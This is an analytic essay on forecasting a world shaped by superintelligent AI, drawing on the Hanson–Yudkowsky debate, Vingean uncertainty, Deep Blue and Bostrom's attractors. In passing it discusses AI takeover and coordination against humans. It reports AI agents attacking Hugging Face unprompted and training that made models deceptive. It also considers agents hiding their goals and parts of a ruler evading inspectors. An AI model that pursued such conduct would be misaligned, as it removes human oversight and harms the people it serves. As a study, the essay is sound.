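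Yudkowsky's attempt to argue about timing from ignorance is less convincing. He reasoned that the number of computing steps a self-improving program needs could be anywhere from almost none to astronomically many, and that 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁹ is a small part of that scale. On a processor doing two billion steps a second, anything below that range takes less than six days and anything above it more than 150 years. He therefore expected either a very sudden rise or one so slow that a faster system would overtake it, though he called this a naive version of the story. The argument treats every power of ten as equally likely, much as Jaynes treated the faces of a die before anyone reported an average. But chip factories, experiments and human laboratories work on timescales of days to years. If a self-improving system needs any of them, its timing most likely falls in the middle of the range.

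The economist James Miller suggested in a post that Hanson and Yudkowsky were partly talking about different periods. Hanson meant the years after the first emulations, and Yudkowsky meant the time after an AI system had begun to improve itself. Both could be right if the second period began long after the first. A forecast about a population of agents would then hold for a while, but nobody could know in advance when it would stop holding.

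### Leads among AI developers

AI companies have since provided evidence on leaks and leads. Since 2023 the strongest publicly available model has come at different times from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, but did not explain in detail how it had trained the model. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model called R1, published its method and let anyone download the model. This looks like the leaky world that Hanson described. Kim and colleagues' finding that accurate models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes also fits that description, although shared training data could explain it too.

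A four-month lead matters more if growth speeds up. It makes the leader 1.26 times as capable as its nearest rival if abilities double once a year, but 16 times as capable if they double every month. A forecaster who tracks only the lag in months could miss the growing gap in capability. The lag between released models may also be misleading, because a company can keep its strongest model for its own use, as UberTool planned to do.

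No single company seems to have a dominant share of computing power. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's digital workers assumed 480,000 chips. If those were the 44 per cent of its chips that OpenAI uses to run existing models, OpenAI had about 1.1 million chips in total, which would draw about 1.5 gigawatts. That is roughly 9 per cent of the 17 gigawatts of AI data centres that the IEA had tracked by September 2026. The two figures are about a year apart, so the true share could easily be half or twice as large. By the rule for large members, a 9 per cent share still allows an effective number of over 100.

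Further up the supply chain, however, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on them. Hanson would expect this dependence to keep any project from getting far ahead of its suppliers and their other customers. But a government that controlled either company could deny chips to everyone else, and would then nearly meet Sandberg's condition of being able to prevent rival development.

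AI systems already contribute to AI research, which is the feedback Yudkowsky had in mind. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved in this way, but only up to the limits of its fixed language model. Developers also use their current models to write code for the next ones. This would give one company a decisive lead only if it helped the leader more than its rivals, who have similar tools. That might happen if the help grows steeply with the quality of the model.

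A coalition might also do what no single agent could. According to Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky feared even a world in which many AI systems improved together. He thought they could inspect one another's code and easily agree to cut humans out of the legal system, which Hanson relied on to protect human property. The July attack on Hugging Face shows that copies can organize quickly around a shared problem. But the copies held no territory and defended nothing for long, so the attack is much weaker evidence about lasting control.

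### Forecasting the result without the moves

A world with one ruler would still be partly predictable, because a forecaster can use an agent's goals and abilities to predict an outcome without predicting each action. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict each turn, but he can predict that they will arrive because he knows that the friend wants to get him there, drives competently and knows the roads.

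Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about mathematics and AI alignment, names this state of mind, in which we are less able to predict a smarter agent's exact actions but more confident about their final result. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains why the actions are hard to predict, using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who always knew where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. A person could work through the program with pencil and paper, as one reader objected, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. At one position a second, a person would need over six years to reproduce each second of its search.

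Chess players measure differences in strength with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is d points higher, the expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal players expect 0.5. A gap of 400 points gives 10/11, or about 0.91, and a gap of 800 points gives 100/101, or about 0.99. Suppose an observer can guess each of the stronger player's moves half the time. The chance of guessing 40 in a row is less than one in a trillion, but the observer can still be 99 per cent sure who will win.

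The observer's confidence that Deep Blue will win does not come from predicting its individual moves. Arbital describes a hypothetical program, RandomBlue, that picks each move at random using the probabilities the observer assigns to Deep Blue's moves. The observer makes the same forecast for both programs at every turn, yet expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A surprising move from Deep Blue suggests a strength that the observer overlooked, while one from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

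Someone who knows how each molecule of a gas is likely to bounce can calculate the pressure by adding up the bounces. The same method fails for Deep Blue. Adding up the probabilities of its moves gives the results of RandomBlue, which picks moves at random with those probabilities, and these are wrong for Deep Blue. The observer also has to know that Deep Blue chose its moves in order to win.

Forecasts of this kind need information about the agent's ability as well as its goal. Deep Blue's programmers knew it would try to win both of its matches against Kasparov, but it lost the first 4–2 in 1996 and won the second 3½–2½ in 1997. A player rated only about 60 Elo points above an opponent would be expected to win by the second score. Elo ratings work because players meet many times under fixed rules, and there will be no comparable record of attempts to take over the world. Starting resources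 also matter. A grandmaster who gives up a queen before the first move may well lose to a good club player, and a superhuman agent that starts with one rented server is at a much greater disadvantage.

### Tracks that lead to a goal

In 1998 Nick Bostrom applied this kind of reasoning to the whole future. He argued that superintelligent agents would have the technology to make the world fit their values, and would not change their most fundamental values. Somebody who knew those values could work out which state of the world would best satisfy them. He called such a state an attractor, because events would move towards it from many different starting points. The "track hypothesis" says that the future has a limited number of courses leading to such states, and that once events are on one of them they will follow it to its end.

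The forecast therefore depends on a list of possible values. Bostrom proposed including those that many of the most influential people would probably hold when somebody built the first superintelligence. A year earlier, *Attractors and Values* (Bostrom, 1997) had described a weaker but still interesting claim one could make, that all advanced civilizations approach some common state, even if we don't know what that state is.

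Bostrom admitted that a forecaster might know what a superintelligence valued and still not know what it would produce. If it valued pleasure, for example, it could be very hard to calculate which arrangement of matter would hold the most, and impossible for a human to imagine living there. He also thought a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless somebody made a serious mistake, but that view now looks too confident. El and Zou's training made language models more deceptive, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, though nobody had asked for either. Mistakes of this kind do not seem rare, so a forecaster would have to consider many values that nobody chose.

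A wrong guess about an agent's goal is worse than no guess. If a player rated 800 points above their opponent secretly wants to lose, perhaps because of a bet, their expected score drops from 0.99 to nearly zero. A forecaster who assumes the player wants to win will almost certainly predict the wrong result because they judged the player's skill correctly. An agent with a reason to hide its goal could exploit this for years.

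Arguments from competition, such as Hanson's wage forecast, require much less knowledge of goals than predicting a single ruler does. If one owner of lawyer ems wants to charge $20 an hour out of vanity, others undercut it and the market price barely moves. Competition makes goals matter less because those who pursue unusual ones lose business. A ruler with the same vanity and no competitors could set the price at $20 and keep it there for a thousand years, so a forecast of the price would have to account for that goal.

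Some outcomes would be the same under almost any ruler. By Omohundro's argument, a ruler that wants as many park benches as possible (Bostrom's example) has reason to gather energy and guard against rivals, and so does one that wants to prove theorems. Arbital notes that we may be surer of an agent's methods than of its goals, just as someone who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could tell that it was designed to carry electricity without knowing what for. A forecaster could therefore predict that a ruler would gather energy without knowing its goal, at least if more energy would help achieve that goal. Whether the ruler would leave any of the energy to humans depends on what its goal is.

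### The many parts of one ruler

Hanson gave another answer to the objection in July 1998, in reply to a list member called Dan C. Dan C. thought that only one superintelligence would matter and that selection would not shape it, since it would control its own motivations. Hanson was puzzled by the idea of a single grand entity in which no part ever copied itself or varied, and asked, "Does it use any form of modularity to deal with complexity?" He assumed only that some of our descendants' parts would expand, with some variety in their strategies. He added that cultures have also had a lot of control over their own motivations, because they choose what to teach their young, and selection has still had a big effect on which cultures exist today.

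The speed of light is some reason to think that a ruler would need semi-independent parts. A signal takes about 0.07 seconds to reach the other side of the Earth. For a mind running a million times faster than ours, as in Yudkowsky's example, that would feel like more than eighteen hours, and an answer would take as long again. Its distant parts would have to decide many things locally, and across a solar system they would have to decide nearly everything that way.

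If a single ruling agent is made of many parts, an outsider might forecast it as economists forecast a large firm or an army, whose departments have budgets, queues and shortages whatever the leader thinks. The total computing done by a million parts may be quite steady, especially if each part deals with local problems unconnected to the others. But the parts would have the same designer and receive the same orders, so a change of plan at the centre would move all of them together. The effective number of independent parts would be large in ordinary times but close to one during such a change, when forecasts would matter most.

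A ruler can control selection among its parts more easily than Hanson's comparison with cultures implies. If one part in a million starts to copy itself 10 per cent a month faster than the rest and the ruler does nothing, its descendants will make up half the population after about 12 years. The ruler can prevent this without finding all of them. Removing just over 9 per cent of them each month stops them gaining on the others, and removing 20 per cent cuts their share by 12 per cent a month. No human culture has been able to inspect its members' minds, but a ruler that could read its parts' code might remove far more than 20 per cent.

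A part that wanted to spread would do best to hide by behaving normally whenever the ruler might be checking. The ruler's inspectors would also be parts, and some of them might deviate too. How well hiding works depends on whether it is easier for such agents to hide a plan or to find one, and we can't work out which from economics or the theory of selection. If hiding is easier, the world under one ruler slowly turns back into a population, and forecasters can again use their methods for predicting populations.
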